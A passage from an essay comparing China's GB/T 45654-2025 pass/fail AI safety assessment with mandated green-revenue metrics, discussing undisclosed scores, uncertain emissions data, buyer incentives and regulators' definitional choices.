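The standard doesn't require providers to show buyers their scores. Providers must disclose the service's intended users and uses, its limitations, summary information about its models and algorithms, and the personal data it collects. The assessment result is either "compliant" or "non-compliant". A hospital might learn that A and B had both passed, but not that 98% of A's answers were acceptable, compared with 91% of B's.

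GB/T 45654-2025 is therefore closer to a pass/fail test than to a mandated metric. It could keep some dangerous services off a shortlist, but buyers choosing among the services that passed would have no official score to compare with private ratings. Publishing the percentages would not be enough to change this, because providers could use different questions. China would also need a common question bank or one independent tester for every service.

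### Where the comparison holds

Many environmental figures are also uncertain, which weakens the contrast with AI. Berg and colleagues report that one major data provider had estimated 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, and about 95% of its figures for emissions elsewhere in supply chains. Green revenue comes from company accounts, but investors are used to making decisions with uncertain environmental data. Hospitals could do the same with safety scores if someone published the margin of error.

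Buyers in both markets can also gain financially from a good result. Nipper and colleagues' point about lawsuits and compliance costs applies to a hospital at least as much as to an investor. Both have a financial reason to prefer a system that causes fewer claims, even if they don't care about strangers.

In both markets, a government has to make choices that private raters could reasonably make differently. The EU decided that carbon credits don't count towards green revenue, and an AI regulator would have to decide whether refusing to answer a harmless question counts as a failure.

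The comparison is strongest when sellers can hide bad ratings. In the aluminium experiment, green revenue led only when companies could leave out a bad rating. That lead depends more on how people treat a missing figure compared with a bad one than on what the figure measures, so a mandated safety score could gain the same advantage over ratings that vendors can hide.
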